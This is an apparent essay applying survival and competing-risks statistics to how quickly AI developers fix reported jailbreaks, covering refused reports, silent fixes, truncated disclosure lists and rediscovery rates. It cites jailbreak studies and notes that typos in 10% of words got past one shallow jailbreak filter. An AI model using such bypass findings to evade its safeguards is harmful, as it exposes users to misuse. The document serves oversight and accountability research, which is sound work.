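The number of refusals matters too. Espuny-Pujol compares two medical datasets in which competing events made up about 40% of all events. Kaplan-Meier overstated the risk by 7.7 percentage points in one and 0.4 in the other. The order of events was nearly the same in both, so timing can't explain much of the difference. A better explanation is that 89% of the patients in the second dataset had no event of any kind, so competing events were too rare to cause much error. An analyst should therefore check the share of all reports that end without a fix. Austin and colleagues advise taking competing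 events seriously when they exceed 10%, and in the ten-report example they are 30%.

### Two ways to compare developers

An analyst may also want to know whether severe failures are fixed sooner than minor ones, or whether one developer is faster than another. To find out, analysts usually fit a regression model that estimates a *hazard ratio*. A ratio of 1.5 means that fixes happen at a 50% higher rate in one group than in the other. When reports can end in several ways, there are two different rates to compare.

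The *cause-specific hazard* is the rate of fixes among reports that are still open. In the ten-report example, five reports were open just before day 21 and the developer fixed one of them that day, a rate of 20%. An analyst can estimate the hazard ratio with an ordinary Cox model, the standard regression for waiting times, by treating refusals and retirements as censored. The same treatment produced the misleading 58%, but it is correct here because the rate describes only reports that are still open.

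The *subdistribution hazard* is the rate of fixes among all reports that haven't been fixed, including those the developer has refused. Just before day 21, 80% of the reports had not been fixed, and that day's fix raised the fixed share by 12 percentage points, so the rate is 0.12/0.80, or 15%. Fine and Gray introduced a regression for this rate in *A Proportional Hazards Model for the Subdistribution of a Competing Risk* (1999). Although nobody is working on the refused reports, counting them makes the rate correspond directly to the cumulative incidence, so the model can predict how likely a report is to end in a fix by a given day.

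The two models can give different results from the same data. Among the heart failure patients, those with cancer had a cause-specific hazard ratio of 0.96 for cardiac death, which is practically no difference. Their Fine-Gray ratio was 0.82, meaning a smaller share of them died of heart disease. This was because cancer raised the rate of death from other causes by 85%, so more of these patients died of something else first. In the same way, a category of jailbreaks could have a low share of fixes only because the developer refuses most reports about it.

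*Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (2026) studies *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that a project either merges or closes without merging. It fits a separate cause-specific model to each outcome. Larger proposals had a lower rate of merging (a hazard ratio of about 0.93), and their rate of rejection was lower by a larger proportion (about 0.83). Both models are needed to see that larger proposals took longer to merge but probably ended in a merge more often.

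#### A developer that refuses the hard reports

Suppose Developer A refuses no reports and fixes the failures in 2% of its open reports each day. Developer B refuses 6% of its open reports each day, mostly hard ones. This leaves its engineers with easier work, so they fix the failures in 3% each day.

| Measure | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes per day, as a share of open reports | 2% | 3% |
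| Median time to fix, with refusals censored | 35 days | 23 days |
| Fixed by day 90, with refusals censored | 84% | 94% |
| Fixed by day 90, cumulative incidence | 84% | 33% |
| Refused by day 90 | 0% | 67% |

A failure reported to Developer B has only a one in three chance of ever being fixed, even though Developer B is ahead on the first three measures and all three would look respectable in an annual report.

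A single Fine-Gray ratio would also hide B's early lead. For the first 13 days, B has fixed a slightly larger share of its reports than A, but it then falls behind because it has few open reports left to fix. The ratio between their subdistribution hazards starts at 1.5 and drops almost to zero, while the Fine-Gray model assumes it stays constant. Plotting the cumulative incidence of every outcome for both developers would be more informative than any one ratio.

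#### Which model to use

A researcher deciding whether to report a failure, or a customer comparing two companies, wants to know the chance of a fix, so they should use the cumulative incidence or the Fine-Gray model. Someone studying whether a new classifier pipeline speeds up repairs should use cause-specific hazards, since a change in the refusal policy could otherwise look like a change in engineering speed. Statistical Horizons, a company that teaches statistics, argues against using the Fine-Gray model for causal questions like this one. Austin and colleagues recommend reporting both cause-specific and Fine-Gray hazards for every type of ending.

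It is easy to fit the wrong model by accident. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, studied what makes programmers delete lines of code and meant to censor any line that they rewrote first. A missing data-processing step kept the rewritten lines in the analysis for another 1,081 days on average. As a result, longer lines seemed to become more protected from deletion as they aged, when in fact that protection faded. Gurov reproduced the faulty results by deliberately fitting a Fine-Gray model. A list of AI failures could easily cause the same error if it records the dates of fixes but not refusals, because every refused report will look like one that is still open.

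Gurov also reviewed 22 studies of how long pieces of code last and found that 20 treated every way of ending as the same event. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) has a similar limitation. It measures the time until a project closes an issue, and finds that issues with instructions for reproducing a problem close at about a 10% higher rate. That could mean that developers solve well-described problems sooner, or that they reject them sooner. For AI failures, the public mostly wants to know which of the two happened.

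### Failures that nobody ever fixes

Some reports are never refused but stay open indefinitely, like the one to SpaceXAI that received only an automated reply. This can be the usual result for ordinary software. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, finds that only 5 to 26% of reports sent in bulk to outside maintainers led to a fix.

A *cure model* estimates how large this group is. The name comes from medicine, where some patients never relapse because their treatment cured them. Here it is unfortunate, because the "cured" failures are the ones that never get fixed. The simplest version divides the failures into two groups:

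S(t) = π + (1 − π) × S₁(t)

π is the share of reported failures that will never be fixed, and S₁(t) is the survival curve for the rest. If π is 30% and the developer fixes 4% of the fixable failures still open each day, 51% of all reported failures remain unfixed after 30 days and 32% after 90. After that, the curve is almost flat, just above 30%.

A curve can look flat while the developer is still slowly fixing the remaining failures. Suppose the developer fixes 0.2% of that 30% each day. After 90 days, 27% of all failures remain, compared with 32% if the 30% are never fixed, and with 100 reports a difference that small could easily be chance. After a year, the figures are 14% and 30%. A cure model therefore needs follow-up that continues long after most of the fixes have happened, which is difficult when companies retire models within a year or two. In the ten-report example, the last fix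 was on day 45 and two reports were still open on day 90, so it would be rash to call those two failures permanent.

Refused reports should not count toward π if the analysis already treats refusal as a separate outcome. Otherwise the same report could count once as refused and again as never fixed.

### A summary when there is no median

The developer in the ten-report example has fixed only 44% of its reports by day 90, so the median time to fix is unknown and may not exist. A Kaplan-Meier estimate that censors the refusals would give a median of 45 days, but that is the median for a hypothetical developer that never refuses a report.

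The *restricted mean time* avoids this problem because it can be calculated even if the developer fixes nothing. It is the average time reports spend waiting within a fixed period, such as the first 90 days, and equals the area under the curve up to the end of that period. A report fixed on day 10 contributes 10 days, and one still unfixed on day 90 contributes 90.

With competing events, the analyst has to decide which wait to average. For the ten reports, the results over 90 days are:

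- 36.5 days until the report ends in any way, including refusal;
- 52.4 days until a fix or the retirement of the model, if refused failures keep working;
- 59.6 days without a fix, if neither refusal nor retirement counts as one.

The middle figure is the most useful for public safety, because it measures how long an attacker could use a failure on average. About 16 of its 52 days come from failures whose reports the developer had already refused. A company that published only the first figure could improve it by refusing reports faster.

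The restricted mean also ranks the two developers from the earlier comparison sensibly. Over 90 days, the average report to Developer A goes about 42 days without a fix, and the average report to Developer B about 64. The result depends on the length of the period, and over 10 days Developer B would come out slightly ahead. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same period for every developer, and that period can't be longer than the time the reports were followed.

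## Whether outsiders can see the reports and the fixes

A survival curve needs a complete list of reports and their outcomes. A developer can compile one from its own records, but outsiders see only part of it. If they miss a fix, they count a repaired failure as still open, and the developer looks slower than it is. If they miss a report, the developer usually looks faster, because hidden reports tend to be the ones still open.

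Unannounced fixes can badly distort a survival curve. Suppose the developer that fixes 2% of its open failures each day announces only half of its fixes. After 90 days, 16% of the failures would still be open, but an outsider relying on announcements would estimate 58%. The outsider's curve would stay above 0.5 however long the study lasted.

Researchers who build their data from announcements miss silent fixes. *The Secret Life of CVEs* found fixes by their CVE numbers, so it leaves out silent ones, and it acknowledges this selection bias. The direction of the bias is unknown, since the silent fixes could have been faster or slower than the others.

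### Confidentiality agreements

Some jailbreak reports stay hidden because the finder has signed a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI both require one from participants in their bounty programs for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the terms quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic forbids participants from disclosing any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its express consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications.

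There is good reason to keep a jailbreak secret until the developer has fixed it, because publishing it earlier gives attackers a working method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but object that the agreements still apply after the fix. They think the terms then protect the company's reputation more than the public. The older norm in software security was an embargo of a few months, during which researchers could privately warn other affected companies. The AI agreements don't make clear whether a researcher may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness.

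Anthropic has a program with looser terms, but it covers only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and doesn't pay for reports. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, report it to other developers, and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic.

Developers have much less reason to keep the dates and outcomes of reports secret than the jailbreak techniques. The day a report arrived, the day it closed and its outcome don't reveal how the jailbreak works. Attackers could still learn from a live list that a serious jailbreak of a particular model exists, which might encourage them to look for it. The developer could reduce that risk by publishing the full list several months late.

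Fear of lawsuits may also keep reports out of the records by giving developers a reason not to acknowledge them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a developer's written record of its models' risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence.

### When only fixed failures appear

If a developer releases each report only after fixing the failure, the effect is the same as leaving out the open reports, and outsiders can't add the missing reports themselves.

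Say that reports arrive evenly over 100 days and that the true times to fix are exponential with a mean of 100 days, which means the developer fixes about 1% of its open failures each day. A report that arrives on day *a* appears in the published list by day 100 only if its fix takes no more than 100 − *a* days. The chance of that is:

1 − e^(−(100 − a)/100)

Averaged over all arrival days, this is 1/e, so about 37% of the reports appear. Their mean time to fix is 28 days, less than a third of the true mean.

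This is right truncation rather than right censoring, because the open reports are missing from the list instead of appearing on it without a fix date. The problem would disappear if the developer also published the arrival dates of the open reports. By day 100, one hundred reports would have been open for a combined total of about 3,680 days and about 37 of them would have been fixed, which gives the correct figure of 100 days per fix.

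Truncation can also create a false trend. Reports from day 10 have 90 days to be fixed and appear on the list, and those that appear took 38 days on average to fix. Reports from day 90 have only 10 days, and those that appear took 5 days on average. On a graph of these averages, the developer would seem to have become almost eight times as fast, even though its speed hadn't changed.

Epidemiologists faced the same problem in 2020. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* describes a sample of people who developed COVID-19 symptoms and died by April 5. Someone whose symptoms began on March 20 would be in the sample only if they died within 16 days, and someone whose symptoms began on March 31 only if they died within five. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* adds that this bias toward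 short delays is largest while an epidemic is growing, because many of the cases are then recent. The bias would also be larger for a developer that receives more reports every month.

#### Correcting for the missing reports

The standard correction compares each fix only with reports that arrived early enough for such a slow fix to appear. Take five published fixes on day 100:

| Report arrived | Longest time to fix that could appear | Actual time to fix |
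|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | 90 days | 60 days |
| Day 20 | 80 days | 10 days |
| Day 40 | 60 days | 30 days |
| Day 70 | 30 days | 20 days |
| Day 90 | 10 days | 5 days |

The calculation works like Kaplan-Meier in reverse, starting with the slowest fix. Three reports arrived by day 40, early enough for a 60-day fix to appear, and one of them took 60 days to fix. An estimated two thirds of fixes therefore take less than 60 days.

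The next slowest fix took 30 days. Excluding the 60-day case, three reports arrived by day 70, including this one. So two thirds of the remaining two thirds, or 44%, take less than 30 days. Repeating the calculation gives 22% below 20 days and 11% below 10. The correction raises the mean from 25 to 33 days and the median from 20 to 30.

Corrections of this kind have worked on real data. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* estimated the incubation period of COVID-19 from 65 early cases in Wuhan. Correcting for truncation raised the mean from 3.49 to 4.69 days. A larger set of 162 cases, collected up to February 9, 2020, gave a corrected mean of 4.84 days.

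However, the correction can't account for fixes that take longer than the longest time available. In the 100-day example, even a perfect correction would raise the mean only from 28 to 42 days, which is the true average for fixes that take less than 100 days. An analyst could assume a shape for the rest of the curve but couldn't use the published cases to check it.

The correction also cannot show how many failures the developer never fixes. If a second developer fixed half of its reported failures at the same speed and ignored the rest, it would publish the same pattern of fix times in a list half as long.

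If developers published the total number of reports they received, outsiders could see the difference. If reports arrive at a steady rate, about 58% of the failures that take less than 100 days to fix would appear by day 100. If the first developer received 100 reports and 37 appear, then about 37/0.58, or 63, will be fixed within 100 days of arriving. The figure for the second developer is only 32.

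The method also assumes that the developer releases every fixed report. Agreements that require the developer's consent let it choose which fixed reports to release. If the developer in the example consented only when a fix took less than 30 days, the published mean would be at most about 14 days, even with years of data.

### Failures that come to light late

Some failures become public only after a long wait, perhaps because the finder lost patience. Barton-Cooper's report to SpaceXAI became public ten months later, in an essay. If SpaceXAI had fixed the jailbreak within a week and thanked him, the essay might never have mentioned it.

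An analyst who learned of the report from that essay, and found that the jailbreak still worked, should count the failure only from about day 300. Statisticians call this delayed entry, or left truncation. Counting from day 0 would make the developer look too slow, because the failure had to survive those 300 days to enter the data at all.

The Kaplan-Meier formula can handle delayed entry if n includes only reports already under observation. In the earlier six-report example, with fixes on days 5, 12 and 30, suppose the analyst adds four failures that came to light 20 days after someone reported them and were still open on day 40. They belong in n on day 30 but not on days 5 or 12:

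5/6 × 3/4 × 6/7 = 0.54

Including them from day 0 would raise the estimated share still unfixed after 30 days from 54% to 68%. If every failure had become known on day 20, nobody could estimate what happened before then.

### How to catch a silent fix

Outsiders can detect silent fixes by keeping a fixed set of known failures and testing all of them on a schedule. With each test, they should record the exact wording, model version, settings and account type, since a change in any of these could look like a fix. The schedule narrows the date of a fix to the interval between two tests.

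Suppose a tester tries one jailbreak 20 times a week, and over eight weeks it works 9, 11, 10, 10, 2, 0, 1 and 1 times. A *change-point analysis* tries every way of splitting the series in two, estimates a success rate for each part, and chooses the split that makes the results most likely. The best split here is after week four, when the rate drops from 50% to 5%. It makes the results more than 200 times as likely as the next best split, after week five. The developer probably changed something, but the jailbreak still works 5% of the time, so it isn't fixed if the threshold for a fix is 1%.

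A large test set will produce some apparent changes by chance. Someone who checks 200 failures a week and accepts a 5% false alarm rate should expect about ten false alarms each week. Using a stricter threshold reduces that number, and so does repeating the test whenever a change appears.

The tester also needs controls to work out what kind of change it was:

| Harmless request in the jailbreak's form | Harmful request asked directly | Unrelated requests | Likely reason the jailbreak stopped working |
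|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers | Refusals as before | Same as before | A repair aimed at the failure |
| Model refuses | Refusals as before | Same as before | A filter that recognizes the jailbreak's form |
| Model answers | More refusals | Different answers | A general model update |
| Model refuses | Model refuses | Model refuses | An outage or a blocked account |

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, used a similar design to track refusals of ordinary text. Every two weeks, they asked several models to repeat the same versions of 3,121 Wikipedia pages. In early September 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% soon afterwards, though OpenAI had announced no such change.

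To check that this wasn't chance, Dai and colleagues ran several pages 100 times each on GPT-4.1. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It also refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 of 100 times, although it had not refused that page in the scheduled tests. Because the 100-try tests began after the spike, they can't show how much the model's refusal rate for that page had risen.

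#### Cheaper ways to notice a change

Repeating hundreds of jailbreaks is expensive, so it helps to know when something about a model has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities of the possible first words, or parts of words, in the reply. At GPT-4.1's prices, this costs about 14 cents a year per model. They monitored 189 services from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They also asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, while Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details.

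Most services don't reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) works without them by finding prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first words, so that even a tiny change to the model can change which word it outputs more often. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog directly confirmed only one, in which Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. A jailbreak that stopped working on that service that day would have stopped because the model had been replaced.

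Neither method can identify what changed. Both would probably also miss a new safeguard classifier, since it doesn't change the main model and shouldn't block a harmless prompt. An alarm is a good reason to retest the jailbreaks immediately, but a fix can also occur without triggering one.

### Old jailbreaks on newer models

A general update can remove a failure that no one set out to fix. Jailbreaks often depend on how a model interprets a particular set of instructions, and retraining for any purpose can change that. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *JailMeter* that smaller models can resist some jailbreaks because they fail to follow the complicated instructions. A company that switched to a smaller model to save money could therefore stop a jailbreak from working without having read the report about it.

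Users are just as safe from the reported failure either way, so the update should count as a fix when measuring how long they were at risk. Someone measuring how quickly the developer responds to reports should treat the update as a competing event.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) found that ChatGPT's replies became less toxic in June 2023, although users' messages didn't. The paper attributes this to updates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But the June version of GPT-3.5 was still almost as vulnerable to known jailbreaks as the March version.

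That comparison comes from Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*. They collected 1,405 jailbreaks that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, and grouped them into families with similar wording. They then tested 55 of them, five from each of the 11 largest families, with 390 forbidden questions on three versions of GPT-3.5. The table gives the share of attempts that got an answer:

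| Version | Question asked directly | Average jailbreak | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% |

The November version didn't refuse more of the direct questions, which it should have done if better general safety training had caused the drop. Adding a jailbreak now made an answer *less* likely, and the model even refused to add 1 and 1 when the request came inside one of the blocked jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks, and the results are consistent with a filter that recognized the jailbreaks' wording.

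If so, OpenAI made a silent fix sometime in the 146 days between the June and November versions. The fix was also shallow, since introducing typos into 10% of the words raised the success rate of the most effective jailbreak from 48% to 86%. We can't calculate the time to fix from these data because nobody knows when OpenAI first heard of each jailbreak. Shen and colleagues also sent their findings to OpenAI and four other organizations. By the time they submitted the paper, only the research group LMSYS had acknowledged the findings.

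In the more recent *JailMeter*, Huang and colleagues repeated 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell in newer models, especially within the same family. These results can't show whether the developers fixed those particular weaknesses or trained models that were safer overall.

Some methods also did much worse than their inventors reported, partly because *JailMeter* counts an attempt as successful only if the model fully answers the harmful question. On 330 responses labeled by hand, eight older ways of judging success were right between 29% and 81% of the time. Someone who compares a new test with an old published success rate could therefore mistake a stricter judge for a fix. Testers can avoid this by saving the old model's answers and grading both sets with the same judge.

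## How often someone else finds the same failure

A slow fix does little harm if the researcher who reported the failure is the only outsider who knows about it and keeps it secret. The danger grows if someone else independently finds the same failure before the developer fixes it. How much a 60-day wait matters therefore depends on how likely this rediscovery is.

### A race between the second finder and the fix

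Suppose that a second finder turns up at a constant rate r per day, and that the developer completes fixes at a constant rate f. The chance that neither has happened by day t is e^(−(r + f)t). Multiplying this by r and adding up over all days gives the probability that the second finder comes first:

∫ r e^(−(r + f)t) dt = r/(r + f)

If rediscovery takes 60 days on average and a fix takes 30, then r is 1/60 and f is 1/30, so someone else finds the failure before it is fixed in one case out of three. In those cases, the fix is still 30 days away on average, because a constant fix rate doesn't depend on how much time has already passed. Averaged over all reports, a second person knows about an unfixed failure for 10 days.

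In this model, a faster fix makes rediscovery before the fix less likely and shortens the exposure when it does happen. If the developer cuts its average fix time from 30 days to 15, the second finder discovers the failure before the fix only one time in five, and then has 15 days on average instead of 30. The average exposure falls from 10 days to 3. But if rediscovery takes ten years on average, a developer that needs 30 days will fix the failure first more than 99% of the time, and fixing it faster gains very little.

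A constant rediscovery rate is a poor assumption when some failures are much easier to find than others. Suppose second finders discover half of all failures after 10 days on average and never discover the rest. If fixes take 30 days on average, second finders will discover 37.5% of failures before they are fixed. A constant rediscovery rate with a mean wait of 50 days gives the same result. Halving the fix time would reduce the figure to 23% with the constant rate, but only to 30% in the mixed case, because the easy failures are found so quickly. A developer would then do better to work out which failures are easy to find and fix those first, which is one reason Anthropic's severity scale includes discoverability.

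The rates can also change suddenly. A new attack tool or a popular post about a jailbreak makes rediscovery more likely for every similar failure at once. Fixes also take some minimum time because they need testing. If every fix took exactly 30 days, the second finder in the first example would find the failure before it was fixed 39% of the time instead of 33%.

### Two estimates from ordinary software

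In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits, programs that take advantage of a vulnerability. A private group had collected them between 2002 and 2016 for vulnerabilities with no public patch. The study measured the time until someone else found the vulnerability and made it public. For the 127 exploits with a known start date and a clear status, the Kaplan-Meier median was 5.07 years. A quarter of the vulnerabilities became public within 1.51 years, and another quarter stayed secret for more than 9.53 years.

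People usually quote a different result from this study, that outsiders find 5.76% of such vulnerabilities in a year. That number is probably too low, because it is the median of the yearly percentages and a few years with many rediscoveries barely affect it. For 30-day periods, the same method gives a median of zero. Ablon and Bogart also fitted a constant-rate model to the survival data and got an average life of 6.9 years, which implies that 13.5% become public in the first year. That estimate may be somewhat too high, because the survival analysis left out exploits of uncertain status and those that stopped working after unrelated changes to the code.

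*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) covers 2,679 vulnerabilities from developers' own records, nearly all of high or critical severity. It counts a vulnerability as rediscovered if at least two parties reported it, which was true of 340, or 12.7%. The share was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for the Android operating system and 3.5% for OpenSSL.

The gap between the two studies is larger over equal periods than their overall percentages suggest. In Herr and colleagues' data, counting effectively stops when the developer releases a patch, since nobody has much reason to report a bug after that. Their 12.7% is therefore the share of vulnerabilities that a second party reported before the patch, and a developer could lower it just by patching faster. If Chrome's fixes took 60 days on average, a 10.8% share would imply an average wait of about 500 days for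 a second report. After three months, second parties had reported 9.5% of the Chrome vulnerabilities and 20.2% of the Android ones, while the constant-rate model for the private exploits gives about 3.5%.

Most of this gap probably comes from differences in the vulnerabilities and in who found them. The private group looked for vulnerabilities it could turn into working exploits, and may have used different methods from people who report bugs for a bounty. Ablon and Bogart also couldn't count rediscoveries that others kept secret. Herr and colleagues counted a rediscovery when any two parties found the same vulnerability, even if one was Google's own automated testing system, which poses no danger to users. Herr and colleagues' figures are a better guide to how often an AI developer will receive duplicate reports, since many people look for failures in the same popular product. The private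 exploits are a better comparison for a jailbreak that takes an expert weeks to find.

Neither study can count criminals who find a vulnerability and tell nobody. Some honest finders are also missing from the records. For example, two groups discovered Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

*Taking Stock* also reports that more than 60% of Chrome and Android rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. The rediscovery rate may drop after an initial burst, but constant rates would produce the same pattern if the average fix took about a month, because patched bugs no longer attract reports. To separate the two explanations, an analyst would need to treat each patch as right-censoring and estimate the rediscovery rate from the bugs still open. That estimate would be unreliable if developers hurry to fix bugs that two people have reported.

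### AI tools that find the same bugs

Both studies predate AI systems that search for vulnerabilities. In April and May 2026, software maintainers discussed these systems' effects in a mailing-list thread titled *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. Greg KH (2026), a Linux kernel developer, wrote that different groups were reporting the same bug within the few days it took to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that people reported "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs more than once, while the invalid reports each seemed to be invalid in a different way. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication" from people using the same tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

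Samba's figure of one third isn't strictly comparable with the 12.7% from 2017, and these are impressions from busy people, but a documented case supports them. *SoK* reports that three parties found the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and that attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with an LLM as already public.

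Some participants in the thread thought it went too far to say that anyone can find the same bug with an LLM. Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, passed on a colleague's objection that LLM services are slow and expensive, so the claim just means that anyone with enough time and money can find any bug. Dahlman (2026) argued that how easily others can find the same bug depends on whether the first finder used a small model on a home computer or spent tens of thousands of dollars.

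*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested how well cheap models can repeat such discoveries. It gave ten models four attempts at each of 95 vulnerabilities that the security company AISLE had found with its own AI system. The best model found 65. When the models also received a short briefing on the code, every model found the same 21 vulnerabilities, and none found 11 others. These results overstate how easily an outsider would find the vulnerabilities, because the researchers told the models which files to examine. Still, they suggest that a vulnerability that was expensive to find the first time may be cheap to find again.

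Fixes have not become noticeably faster. *SoK* found that at the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys vulnerability reports and passes them to software makers, the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. But in the first ten months of 2026, public vulnerability records credited 2.6 times as many different finders as in the same months of 2025. Suppose a fix takes 100 days on average, and more finders with better tools cut the average time to rediscovery from 1,000 days to 200. The chance that someone else finds the failure before it is fixed then rises from 9% to 33%, even though the developer takes no longer to fix it.

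### When two jailbreaks are the same failure

Nobody appears to have published a rediscovery rate for jailbreaks, and it probably varies widely. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute describes breaking one model in about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. A model released six months later took more than seven hours. Within one model, getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, while getting other harmful content took about 10 minutes. Many people will find a failure that takes only 10 minutes to find, however quickly the developer responds.

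Measuring the rate of rediscovery requires a rule for deciding when two people have found the same failure. For software, Simecek and colleagues required a finding to match the original vulnerability's location in the code, its cause, the conditions an attacker needs and the resulting harm. Jailbreaks have no location in the code, and anyone can reword them. Rediscovery almost never happens if every wording counts as a separate failure, but it happens daily if all jailbreaks count as one failure, which no developer ever fixes.

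A workable rule would treat two reports as one failure if they use the same basic method to get past the same safeguard. Someone should apply it before the developer starts the repair. If the developer instead groups reports afterward by whether its fix stops them, a narrow fix will create more "separate" failures than a broad one, and each may have a short repair time.

Suppose three people report variants of one jailbreak on days 0, 20 and 50, and a single fix stops all three on day 60. The developer also received two unrelated reports on day 0, and both are still open.

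| Rule | Cases | Recorded times to fix | Share fixed by day 60 | Share found again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge the variants, count from the first report | 3 | 60 days | 33% | 33% |
| Merge the variants, count from the latest report | 3 | 10 days | 33% | 33% |
| Treat each variant as a new failure | 5 | 10, 40 and 60 days | 60% | 0% |

As with exact duplicates, the clock should start with the first report. Counting each variant as a separate failure makes the developer appear to fix failures faster and to fix a larger share of them. It also hides that two more people found the jailbreak during the wait for a fix.

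The rule changed the estimate in the software research. *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) reports that the first version of *Taking Stock* covered more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and put rediscovery at 15% to 20% within a year. Herr and colleagues then learned that many of Chrome's "duplicates" came from a single automated system or from one person reporting twice. They checked the records by hand and limited the Chrome data to stable releases. The revised paper covers 2,679 cases and puts the rate at 12.7%.

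They still counted two people as independent finders when both had used the same tool, which makes sense because attackers can use the tool too. Someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum can misuse it just as easily as someone who finds it independently, but has not rediscovered it. A record should therefore note where each reporter got the idea, if the reporter is willing to say.

#### One jailbreak, several companies

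When the same jailbreak works on several companies' models, each company needs its own case, with the clock starting when that company receives the report. These cases should be linked and counted as one failure when measuring rediscovery, because a person who finds the jailbreak in one model can try it on the others within minutes.

A quick fix at one company can even put other companies' users at greater risk if it makes the method public. Ablon and Bogart describe a vulnerability in Microsoft code that had been copied into another product. Somebody found and patched it in the Microsoft product, but attackers could still use it in the other one. Bagnall points out that AI tools can help attackers work out an exploit from a patch or an announcement, which makes it more important that everyone patches at the same time.

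### Estimating how many failures nobody has found

The overlap between two teams' findings can also show roughly how many failures exist. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose two teams test the same model. One finds 20 failures and the other finds 15, with 5 in common. The second team found 5 of the first team's 20, or a quarter. If it found a quarter of all failures, its 15 must be a quarter of the total:

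20 × 15 / 5 = 60

The teams found 30 different failures between them, so about 30 of the estimated 60 remain to be found. The estimate is rough, because one more match would lower the total to 50 and one fewer would raise it to 75.

The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that all failures are equally easy to find. Testers tend to read the same papers and use the same tools, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Unequal difficulty has the same effect. Suppose there are 200 failures, 20 easy and 180 hard. Each team finds 10 of the easy ones, with about 5 in common. The first team also finds 10 hard failures and the second finds 5, probably all different. The teams' totals are again 20 and 15 with about 5 in common, and the formula gives 60 instead of 200.

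The results of Simecek and colleagues show how unrealistic the assumptions can be. Of the 95 vulnerabilities, 21 were found by all ten models and 11 by none. If the vulnerabilities had been equally easy to find and the models had worked independently, we would expect fewer than one in each group.

The estimate can also be too high if the teams divide up the work. If one team tests only questions about biology and the other only cybersecurity, they may find no failures in common, and the formula then gives no estimate because it divides by zero. Counting variants as separate failures also reduces the overlap and inflates the total. If the developer fixes some failures between the two tests, the second team can't find them again, which also makes the estimate too high. But for most teams testing the same version of a model on the same subjects, 60 is better read as a minimum.

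A small overlap means that a second finder is unlikely to hit on the same jailbreak, but it may also be a sign of a weak model. Ablon and Bogart point out that overlap can be small either because vulnerabilities are very hard to find or because there are a great many of them. If there are a great many, fixing the reported jailbreak quickly protects few people. The teams' working hours help to distinguish the two cases, since finding 30 different failures in a week suggests a much weaker model than finding 30 in a year.

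## Which records hold the dates

For each failure, a survival analysis needs the date the developer received the report, the date the wait for a fix ended, and the reason it ended. Many records hold one of these dates, but no public record appears to hold both for failures of AI models, so an analyst has to know what each source leaves out.

| Record | Dates it holds | Date of a fix? | Cases it misses |
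|---|---|---|---|
| CVE records | Reservation of the number, publication, last update | Only in an optional timeline | Most jailbreaks |
| Public issue trackers | Report, comments, closing, reopening | No, only the closing | Anything people report privately |
| Bounty platforms | Report, first response, triage, resolution | Yes, but rarely public | Reports outside the company's rules |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Report, publication | Only if the developer shares it | Reports sent straight to developers |
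| AI incident databases | Incident, news coverage | Rarely | Most failures that never reach the news |
| EU incident filings | Incident, filing | Sometimes, but not public | Failures that cause no serious harm |
| California incident filings | Incident, filing | Not required | Nearly all jailbreaks |
| FLARE-AI reports | Creation of the report | No | Reports sent by other routes |
| Anthropic's vulnerability ledger | Commitment, discovery | Not listed for each entry | Failures of AI models |

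None of these records routinely includes the date on which someone outside the company confirmed a fix.

### Vulnerability catalogues, bounties and legal filings

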